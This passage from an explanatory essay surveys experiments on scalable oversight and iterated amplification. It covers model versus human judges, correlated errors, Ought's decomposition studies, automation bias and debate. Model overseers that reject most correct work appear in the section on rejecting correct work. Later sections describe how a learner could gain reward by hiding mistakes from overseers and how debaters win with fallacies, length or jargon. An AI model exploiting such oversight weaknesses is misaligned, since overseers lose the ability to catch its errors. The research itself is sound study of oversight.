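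All of these experiments use questions with known answers. Much of an overseer's work on something like the transit question would be judging how good an argument is, with no answer to check against. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on a task of this kind, using 631 speeches on topics such as whether to ban anonymous posts online. People had written some of the speeches, and computer systems had produced or assembled the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and 23 language models did the same.

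Several models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The larger models also ranked the speeches much as people did on average, but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B and the human raters both gave speeches by expert human debaters an average of about 4. Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, nearly two points below the human average.

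Whether this matters depends on how the overseer uses the scores. A model may do almost as well as a person if H only has to choose the better of two subanswers. But if H discards every subanswer that scores below 3, a model will discard many that a person would have kept, and the final answer will be based on less information.

The best stand-in also depends on the measure of agreement. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with individual raters better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, because the spread of its scores was closer to theirs. But the larger model ranked the speeches more like people did.

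### Measuring shared mistakes

Correlated errors, where two judges make mistakes on the same questions, need a separate measure from agreement, because accurate judges often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, two judges who are each right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated will both be right on 81% of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that allows for this. It applies to multiple-choice questions and has three steps:

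1. Calculate the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add the products, and average the totals over all questions. This is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities.
2. Calculate the agreement expected by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options, this is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1). The second term covers the cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.
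3. Calculate CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. A value of 1 means they always agree, and a negative value means they agree less often than they would by chance.

For example, suppose two models each answer ten questions with four options, are certain of every answer, and get seven right. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. The result depends on where their mistakes fall:

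| The models' mistakes | Questions with the same answer | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| All on different questions | 4 of 10 | (0.4 − 0.52)/0.48 = −0.25 |
| Two questions in common, with the same wrong answer on one | 7 of 10 | (0.7 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.38 |
| All three in common, with the same wrong answers | 10 of 10 | (1 − 0.52)/0.48 = 1 |

Both models score 70% in every row, so their accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

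The same calculation gives a rough figure for the people and GPT-4o in the COVID-19 experiment. With accuracies of 70.1% and 69.8% on true-or-false claims, they would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. They agreed 67.9% of the time, which gives (0.679 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.24. With the personas, the figure falls to just over 0.1, because GPT-4o became more accurate without agreeing with people more often. GPT-4o therefore shared only a small part of the people's pattern of mistakes, and some of that overlap would arise because a few claims are harder than the rest.

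### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured how similar each model's answers were to those of other developers' models in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after adjusting for chance. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models all predate February 2025, so the trend may not hold for today's much stronger ones.

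They also found that models rate answers higher when they come from similar models. Nine models judged whether 39 others had answered questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks than their accuracy explained. This might also partly explain why the strongest judges that Sternlicht and colleagues tested rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by expert human debaters.

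In amplification, this kind of similarity would make it harder for H to catch mistakes by the learner, X. Suppose X gets 10 of 100 subquestions wrong, and H would also get 10 wrong unaided. If their mistakes are unrelated, H will be wrong on about one of X's ten and has a chance to notice the other nine. If their mistakes are identical, H will accept all ten, and X will then train on answers built from them. An experiment that uses similar models as overseer and learner could therefore make amplification look less reliable than it would be with a person, at least on questions where the person knows enough to notice a mistake.

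Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem if the voters are also similar models. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss each debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% compared with 8.6%). In panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come only from mixing the models.

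Differences between overseer and learner can also help in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels, with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The large model improved more on tasks where its answers had been less like the small model's. Differences in the accuracy gap between the two models explained part of this, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for them. A person whose knowledge differs from X's might therefore teach it more than another language model could. But Burns and colleagues worried that X would find human mistakes especially easy to imitate. To find out which effect is stronger, experimenters would need people and models to label the same training questions.

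### Rejecting correct work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how model overseers react when an answer comes with a description of how another model supposedly reached it. Some of the overseers rejected too many answers. Research on people who work with automated systems had suggested that a detailed description might make an overseer too trusting, and a model overseer that shared the learner's mistakes might also accept too many answers.

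Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The overseer saw four candidates, extracts from customer reviews and a recommendation. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, in which case one of the reviews revealed the error. It came with no explanation, a short list of steps, a detailed check of each requirement, or a detailed check plus a claim that the requirement in question had been verified a second time. The explanations were generated from a template, so they were not evidence that anyone had checked the recommendation.

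Five models made 4,551 usable judgements. They caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail in the explanations, but three of them rejected far more correct recommendations when the explanation was detailed.

| Overseer | Correct work rejected: no explanation, then longest explanation | The same, with each review labelled by restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58%, 96% | 25%, 65% |
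| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53%, 75% | 26%, 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37%, 58% | 5%, 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22%, 30% and 26%, 37% | No clear change |

In the main version, the reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about, and the three models gave this as the reason for about 60% of their mistaken rejections. Labelling the reviews eliminated that complaint, but the models still rejected more correct work as the explanations got longer. In around half of the remaining mistaken rejections, they treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. A more detailed explanation contains more claims, and the models seem to have expected proof of each one.

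Chen and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the overseers more suspicious but no worse at telling good work from bad. They use a standard measure, d′, which is z(share of bad work rejected) − z(share of good work rejected), where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For the five models together, d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. However, Qwen's d′, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. An overseer that rejects all the bad work and 96% of the good work barely distinguishes between them. Qwen's confidence didn't help identify its errors either, averaging 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

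These tasks are much simpler than most of what an amplification overseer would face, and the error was always easy to see. A long explanation might still hide an error that takes more work to find. In other settings, stand-ins can accept arguments too readily, as Kenton and colleagues' judge did with its consultant's.

If H is as suspicious as Qwen and asks for the reasoning behind each subanswer, it might reject most of the correct ones and have little left to combine. If X is also rewarded based on H's verdicts, it will get more reward by giving the same answer with less explanation, which would make its mistakes harder for a person to find later. Chen and colleagues did not give the restaurant tasks to people, so it is unknown whether a human overseer would react the same way.

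## What happened when people did the decomposing?

Experimenters can also do the reverse and put people in the roles that models would play. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed this for debate, with two people arguing and a third judging. The language models of the time couldn't hold a real debate, but whether people are good enough judges didn't depend on the models, so experimenters could study it without waiting for better ones. Designers of computer systems use a similar technique called "Wizard of Oz", in which a person plays the part of the machine, but that person is hidden and the debaters would not be.

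With the same substitution in amplification, people act as both the learner, X, and the overseer, H. Ought was already running such experiments in 2018.

Irving and Askell tried some debates informally. In one game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about what it shows before a judge who can't see it. At the end, each debater reveals a single pixel, the only evidence that can't be a lie. The honest player usually wins by pressing the liar about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel settles the dispute. But the judge can also expose the liar without following the argument, by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This works because people find it hard to invent details that quickly. An AI system might not, so using a person in place of a model can also mislead an experimenter.

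In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge had misunderstood the question, the honest expert never found out, and the dishonest expert won. In the next debate, on a different question, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest expert. An overseer in amplification could misread a question in the same way. Whoever answers the subquestions would be even less likely to notice, because they never see the original question.

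Irving and Askell were hopeful partly because AI developers don't need results that hold for ordinary people, since they can train their judges and drop the ones who do badly. Most participants in Ought's experiments had little chance to practise.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020). A volunteer programmer spent ten minutes on a problem and left, and a new player took over the code and a shared document of notes. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an idea and a working program. The site checks the final answer automatically. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

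A simple puzzle on the site asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. For 100 there are about 190 million, so a program has to count them without listing them. A player who saw how to do this could leave the next player a smaller task: write a function w(n, k) that counts the ways to make n from whole numbers no larger than k. A sum either contains k or it doesn't, so

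w(n, k) = w(n − k, k) + w(n, k − 1)

The next player could program this in ten minutes without knowing what it was for, and a third could run w(100, 99) to get the answer. The hard part is finding such a task and describing it clearly within ten minutes.

Players solved four of the 40 problems they started. These are some of the relays that Goldhaber and Evans describe:

| Problem | Length of the relay | Result |
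|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 turns | Solved, with each player building on the last one's work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | Good progress on the mathematics, but no answer |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 turns | An answer that was wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | No answer; one line of the code was wrong |

In the longest relay, the program kept a record of which digits a number contained and marked the first digit incorrectly. The error was still in the code when it reached the last player. By then the relay had taken nearly seven hours, but no single player had enough time to understand the problem and search the code for the mistake.

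The low score of four out of 40 is hard to blame on splitting up the problems, because most of them got very little time. Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, an average of seven per problem, or 70 minutes. Fifteen problems had fewer than five turns. One person working alone might not have solved many of them in that time either, and some of the volunteers couldn't have solved these problems alone at all.

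Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare the relay with people working alone. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" on these problems. In reply to a question about the post, Goldhaber wrote that the experiment hadn't been very informative about factored cognition, because any of the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

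The players' own accounts are more useful. One player, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's post, remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a task that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the problem and the code.

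Players also learned to spend part of a turn helping the next person. They tidied the notes, marked which parts were worth reading, and wrote tests for pieces of the program. In at least one document, they proposed setting aside whole turns for this. People usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to solve as much as possible themselves, and few volunteers played that often.

The relay also only loosely imitates amplification. A relay player inherits everything earlier players did, whereas someone answering a subquestion in amplification sees only that subquestion, so most participants wouldn't have to read the ten-page document. The overseer would still have to find tasks like the primality test, which the relay players failed to do on many of the problems.

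### Reading questions at 90 seconds a turn

Ought's other experiments that autumn were closer to amplification. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations used a web app called Mosaic. In most sessions, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person answered or split one question at a time, usually in 90 seconds.

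Groups using decomposition took at least one or two hours on a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes, so they finished only a few. Distillation is supposed to remove this slowness, so the slowness alone isn't evidence against amplification. But it made the experiments expensive, and an hour was too short to find out whether the groups would have reached the right answers.

Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and said the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

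The sessions changed how Ought planned its experiments. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much they could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters each. It also wanted groups that stayed together long enough to become good at splitting questions. To save time, it added participants called oracles, who had all the background information and no limits, to answer the subquestions that were least interesting to split. An oracle is in effect a human stand-in for X late in training.

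### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought moved from splitting problems to splitting the work of checking an expert's answer, as its *What we do and why* (2019) describes. By October, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week.

The main published result is in Ought (2020), *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert (an Ought employee) read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, and another expert added quotations from the review that might undermine each step.

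Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotations. Participants had not read the review. Each saw just one step, such as a single subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was to be true.

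At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by picking a percentile and a threshold. If four people gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for instance, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail any threshold above that. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| Depth | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
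| 0 | 8% | 2 of 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 36% | 9 of 11 | 65% |
| 2 | 42% | 10 of 11 | 69% |

At depth 0, the participants were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 claims right (39%). Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%. The arguments therefore helped, but the results at depths 1 and 2 differ by about one claim, and Ought doesn't treat that difference as real. This is disappointing for amplification, which depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones.

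These figures also flatter the method, because Ought chose the best percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. Other choices at depth 2 gave worse results:

| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, close to the lowest estimate | 29% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 55% |

The results were this sensitive because people shown the same step with the same evidence disagreed widely. They also tended to believe the steps, with average estimates above 50% for most of them, even in arguments for false claims. The best rule compensated for this by letting the most sceptical judge of each step largely decide.

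This rule becomes harder to satisfy as arguments get longer. The depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and the group accepted 42% of the true claims. That is about what we would expect if the group passed each step of a true argument 81% of the time, since 0.81 to the power of 4.2 is roughly 0.42. At the same rate, the group would accept fewer than 2% of true claims whose arguments had 20 steps. Ought hoped to reach depth 5 and whole collections of books, which would require far more reliable judgements of each step.

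### Evidence that no single step contains

Ought also examined nine false claims that the group had accepted using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. In eight cases, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together these sound convincing, but they don't establish that the reviewer was glad about the political statement. In fact, the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert on the other side couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review showed it.

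Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer mentioned elsewhere that one of them had finished college, but the clues to their age were scattered, and no short quotation could correct the impression left by the misleading ones. True claims failed in a similar way, because a paragraph might make it obvious that the reviewer liked a film even though no single sentence did.

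Someone who had read the whole review would have got most of these right. A person using subanswers to compare two transit designs would face the same difficulty if none of the subanswers contained the important fact, such as how two separate delays affect each other.

Ought lists several other weaknesses in the experiment. The same employees wrote the claims and the arguments, and they knew the experiment's purpose. Some judges at depth 2 saw more text than judges at depth 1, some participants judged several steps of the same argument, and the instructions changed along the way. Ought thought larger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the expert's own words would all help.

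Ought doesn't seem to have published those experiments, though Evans (2020) shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that they didn't look very conclusive and asked whether there was anything newer, but nobody answered. Ought turned to language models instead, with its 2022 software library and tutorial.

### A rule splits the book and people judge the pieces

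Other researchers kept people for only part of the overseer's work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could process only about 1,500 at once.

A fixed rule cut each book into passages. GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised groups of about a dozen of those summaries, and continued until a single summary remained. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries it had written. The model was then trained with a reward model learned from these comparisons. People judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was based on, so nobody had to read the whole book. Getting each judgement from someone who had read the book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

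Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They left out the final distillation, so no model learned to go from book to summary in one step. A program chose the subquestions, while people supplied the value judgements, such as which events in a chapter matter most.

To test the result, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Its summaries of whole books were also rated lower than its work on any of the separate steps, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

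Some of those mistakes came from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a proposal of marriage. A person comparing that summary with the same passage would have had little reason to mark it wrong. Wu and colleagues also worried about details that are too small to appear in any chapter summary but together show, for example, two characters slowly falling in love. They thought a learned way of splitting the text might solve some of these problems, though perhaps not the last one.

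The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a way to summarise books, since current models can take in a whole novel at once. But people still can't read a novel in a few minutes, so checking the summary is still hard.

### A model learns to split programs for people

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a splitting method on what human judges would find helpful, which the fixed rule for books ignored. GPT-4 wrote programs for competition problems, and people tried to repair the ones that didn't work. Before they started, a model reorganised each program into smaller functions and described each one's purpose, without changing what the program did.

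Wen and colleagues measured how much a split helped by following the repair. If s(t) is the share of tests the program passes after t minutes, the "assistive value" of the split over a session of T minutes is

∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

For example, suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone fixes it completely. In a one-hour session, a fix after 30 minutes gives a score of 0.4 × 30 + 1 × 30 = 42, and a fix after 10 minutes gives 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. The measure rewards both speed and partial progress.

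The researchers collected such scores for different splits of the same programs, along with the repairers' comments on what had helped. They showed GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse splits with these comments. GPT-4 then criticised its first attempt at splitting a new program, wrote improved versions, and chose the one it predicted would help most.

The human study took 177 hours and involved 30 programmers, 11 of them experts. It used 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve.

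| Repairers | Programs fully repaired without a split | With the learned split | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% | 2.4 times |

With the split, experts and non-experts each repaired ten more of the 30 programs, and the non-experts did about as well as experts without it. Almost all the benefit came on hard problems. In one program, the split put two special cases into their own functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. The learned splits also worked better than a fixed rule that moved every loop and condition into a separate function.

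When people compared two splits of the same program without trying the repair, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked correctly 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. If people predict this poorly on other tasks, human overseers may not know whether they have chosen good subquestions until someone has tried to answer them.

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4 use the splits to repair its own programs. Their figures imply that it fixed only about 4% and 7% of its failing programs on the two problem sets from which the people's problems were drawn. The comparison with people is rough, since they could spend more than an hour on each repair. Still, an experimenter who had used GPT-4 in place of people would have seen only a small benefit from the splits, even though people benefited a lot.

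The non-experts were still capable programmers, and Wen and colleagues didn't test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook. Models have since become much better at competitive programming, so few would now need this kind of help on these problems, but the finding about people's intuition doesn't depend on how good the models are.

### What the failures say about people

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks Ought's relay confirmed what any large company already shows, that people are bad at dividing intellectual work into pieces that others can do without understanding the whole. He doesn't expect good intentions to fix this, since most office workers already mean well, and he sees coordination as the scarce resource. He accepts that some work, such as assembly-line work, splits easily. But amplification requires splitting nearly every question, and a single important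 question that nobody can split could spoil the answer.

Wentworth also passes on a relay player's story that the notes were mostly useless, and that problems got solved when one person ignored the notes and worked out the whole answer in a single turn. That doesn't fit Prize Strings, where the players built on one another's work, but it could be true of the other three solved problems.

Amplification depends on whether each person can contribute without learning most of the job. Some of Wentworth's critics reply that companies grow because groups achieve more than individuals, but this misses his point, since a hundred people also have a hundred times as many hours. An engineer who agrees with Wentworth described teams of ten in which everybody had to keep explaining things to everybody else, and doubted that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could have finished anything.

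A better reply is that the relay was an unfair test. Before anyone played, one researcher who disagrees with Wentworth predicted that ten minutes would be far too short for the harder problems, and would have been much more optimistic about 30. The players were also mostly strangers with little practice and basic software. A company has to teach its working methods to every new employee, whereas researchers can develop a method once and have every copy of a model follow it. The copies also have no careers to protect. Wentworth found the point about shared methods convincing, and thought that testing such methods on people should be a high priority if amplification depends on them.

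The complaint about time seems right for the relay, where the average problem got 70 minutes in total. It is a weaker defence of the film-review experiment, where the judges went wrong mostly because they weren't shown the evidence they needed. More time with the same two quotations wouldn't have told them that an activist had finished college. The novel-reading model made the same kind of mistake about a dance. Larger trees might help if someone thinks to ask for the missing context, but the person who needs it often can't tell that anything is missing.

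Wen and colleagues' results are the best evidence that splitting can help people a great deal. However, their programmers could see the whole problem and the whole program, so the study doesn't show that people can work well when they see only a piece. It suggests that skill at splitting can be learned, since five examples of what had helped real repairers were enough to improve GPT-4's choices. People might learn from the same sort of feedback, but none of these experiments gave people measurements of how much their own splits had helped.

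## Which human failures do the stand-ins leave out?

An overseer written as a program doesn't get tired, misunderstand a word or start to trust the learner after a run of correct answers. Language models do misjudge answers, but often for different reasons than people do. An experiment with a stand-in can therefore succeed even if the same set-up would fail with a person.

### Trusting the model too much

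People who know that a machine is usually right tend to accept its answers without looking hard for errors, which psychologists call automation bias. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An overseer who reads the learner's answer first and then checks it is prone to both.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people checked a model's answers. Every question had two possible answers and came from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. Few participants would have known much about any of these.

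In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of the four. Participants first guessed on their own, then questioned the model freely and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The instructions suggested ways to expose the model's mistakes, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

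| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The participants would have done better by copying the model's answer every time, although the gap for those who read both arguments could be due to chance. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered that question correctly. But the published figures imply that participants also gave about 100 wrong answers where the model was right.

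Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people avoided the model's mistake. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies, so careful questioning corrected about a fifth of the model's mistakes. Reading both arguments made people less willing to adopt the model's answer, and more accurate when that answer was wrong.

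The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

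Participants got 74% right without the guiding questions and 73% with them, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Finding nothing wrong with an answer is some evidence for it, and a better search makes that evidence stronger. Suppose a search exposes half of the model's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer should become 86% confident after finding nothing, since 0.75/(0.75 + 0.125) is 0.86, and should drop to zero after finding an error. Average confidence in the wrong answers would then fall from 75% to 43%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so their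 searches probably missed most of the errors, and they gave too much weight to finding nothing.

The guiding questions were similar to the subquestions an overseer would ask. Experts thought that only 39% of the ones GPT-4 had written for the 12 questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A human overseer, H, who relied on similar suggestions from the learner, X, would spend most of the time on questions that wouldn't expose X's mistake.

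Amplification needs H and X together to do better than X alone, but in both experiments the person and the model together did slightly worse than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues note that they tested only simple methods and that their results provide little evidence about how well better ones would work. But the failure would be serious in a tree of subquestions, because X will train on its own mistakes if H accepts its answers at every level. People may also defer more to X as it improves, while its remaining mistakes become rarer and harder to find. A good record on hard questions is a poor guide to where those mistakes will be, since AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

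The hand-coded H for permutation powering accepts every answer X gives, so in a sense it defers completely. However, it combines those answers by a correct rule, and its reliance on X never increases because of X's record. Some language models accept wrong answers too readily and others reject correct ones, but neither tendency predicts how far a person would defer.

### Tired and careless overseers

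Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid 400 people to each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. They accepted only people with a perfect approval rating for earlier work, set a minimum time for reading each speech, and offered a bonus for the right answer. They still discarded 31 of the 400 for failing a simple check on the story or reading implausibly fast.

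These sessions took about 15 minutes, whereas an overseer might do similar work all day. Even at the rate of carelessness Liu and colleagues found, a tree that gave each of its 31 decisions to a different person would include at least one careless person more than 90% of the time.

Careful people also sometimes enter an answer they didn't intend. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, four participants seem to have entered the opposite of the answer they meant, and all four entries happened to be right. The researchers found these slips only because they were reviewing cases where the person had been right and the model wrong, so they probably missed others.

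Training should remove most random slips, but tiredness may do more lasting harm. Approving the answer already on the screen is easiest for a tired overseer, so tiredness would increase deference instead of producing scattered errors. It would probably also affect long, dull questions more than short ones, and X could learn that pattern.

The scripted teachers that make random mistakes imitate human slips at a constant rate, which doesn't rise over a session or on longer questions. A language model usually handles each request independently, so its thousandth verdict of the day should be as reliable as its first. Long inputs can still cause mistakes, though for reasons other than boredom.

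### Two readings of the same question

A human overseer's question can have several meanings, unlike σ³(1) in permutation powering, which has only one. For example, an overseer who asks "What would the new line cost?" might want the total cost over 30 years, while X takes the question to mean construction and answers $2 billion. If running the line costs another $100 million a year, the total is $5 billion. The overseer then compares $2 billion with the other design's total of $4 billion and picks the more expensive design.

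Someone checking this work one step at a time could easily miss the mistake, because X correctly answered one reading of the question and the overseer compared the two numbers correctly. Training could then hide the ambiguity, since X may learn to give whichever figure is more common, even to overseers who want the other one.

Hand-coded overseers can't reproduce misunderstandings of ambiguous questions because their questions are formal. Language models can misread ordinary English, but many experiments use the same model to ask and answer the questions. Both copies will probably favour the same reading, in which case the ambiguity does no harm. A person and a model are more likely to differ, so these experiments may make ambiguous questions look safer than they are. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in amplification.

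### A mistake that every overseer makes

In an online discussion of how amplification would translate a text, Wei Dai raised the harder case of the whole field of linguistics being wrong about some concept. Every overseer who had learned linguistics would make the same mistake, so asking more people or repeating the question wouldn't help. Another participant agreed, but thought the system might recover if someone reported that the final translation was wrong.

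The system would then have to find which step to change. Suppose a sentence has two possible meanings and the target language requires the translator to choose one. Two large branches of the tree each estimate how likely one of the meanings is. If the system chooses wrongly, the error could be anywhere in either branch, or it could come from many small misjudgements. A programmer debugging ordinary translation software can notice that an intermediate result sounds wrong, but an overseer who sees only one step and shares the misconception cannot.

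City planners could share a misconception. Suppose they had all learned to assume that a new road doesn't change how many trips people make. Their estimates of traffic, pollution and travel time would all depend on that assumption, and they would look reliable because they agreed with one another.

A bug in a hand-coded overseer has a similar effect, so experimenters can use such a bug to study how a shared error spreads. Language models also share errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models mark answers right or wrong. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, barely above the best single judge's 89.55%, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that when most of a panel of identical models had the same false belief, majority voting kept the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

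However, these are errors that the models share or that experimenters gave them. We can't learn from these errors which of a profession's beliefs are wrong. Models trained on that profession's writing may well have picked up some of its misconceptions, but an experimenter who takes the correct answers from the same writing won't notice them.

### Overseers who want different things

Even overseers who make no factual mistakes may disagree about what matters. For example, three planners who have read the same facts about three transit designs may rank them differently because one cares most about punctuality, one about cost and one about access for poorer neighbourhoods.

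| Planner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Access | C | A | B |

If the overseer at the top asks all three planners to vote on each pair of designs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each planner's preferences are consistent, but their combined votes don't pick a best design. The final answer then depends on the order of the subquestions. C wins if A is compared with B first and the winner with C, while A wins if B is compared with C first and the winner with A.

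Training on these answers would teach X the majority answer to each comparison, so it would reproduce the same circle instead of resolving the disagreement. The problem would be visible only if someone asked for all three comparisons at once.

Christiano expects overseers to make few such value judgements. He thinks they would mostly help build a process that responds sensibly to evidence, and leave the weighing to it. In the transit case, that might mean asking how residents value their time instead of supplying a figure. A critic replied that any answer in free text involves a value judgement, even if nobody asked for one. The critic seems right about the transit question, since someone still has to decide which residents to ask and how to combine their answers.

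Hand-coded overseers have no values to disagree about. Copies of one language model will mostly agree, so a tree made of them is likely to be more consistent than one made of people. Experimenters can vary the models' instructions to create disagreement, but the result may not resemble human disagreement, as the personas in the COVID-19 experiment showed.

### Convincing and wrong

Liu and colleagues' main aim was to find out whether debaters can win by how they argue. Two language models argued over who had committed a crime, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four tactics:

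- leaning on information that the reader had seen early
- adding length
- adding jargon
- using fallacies such as a false choice between two options

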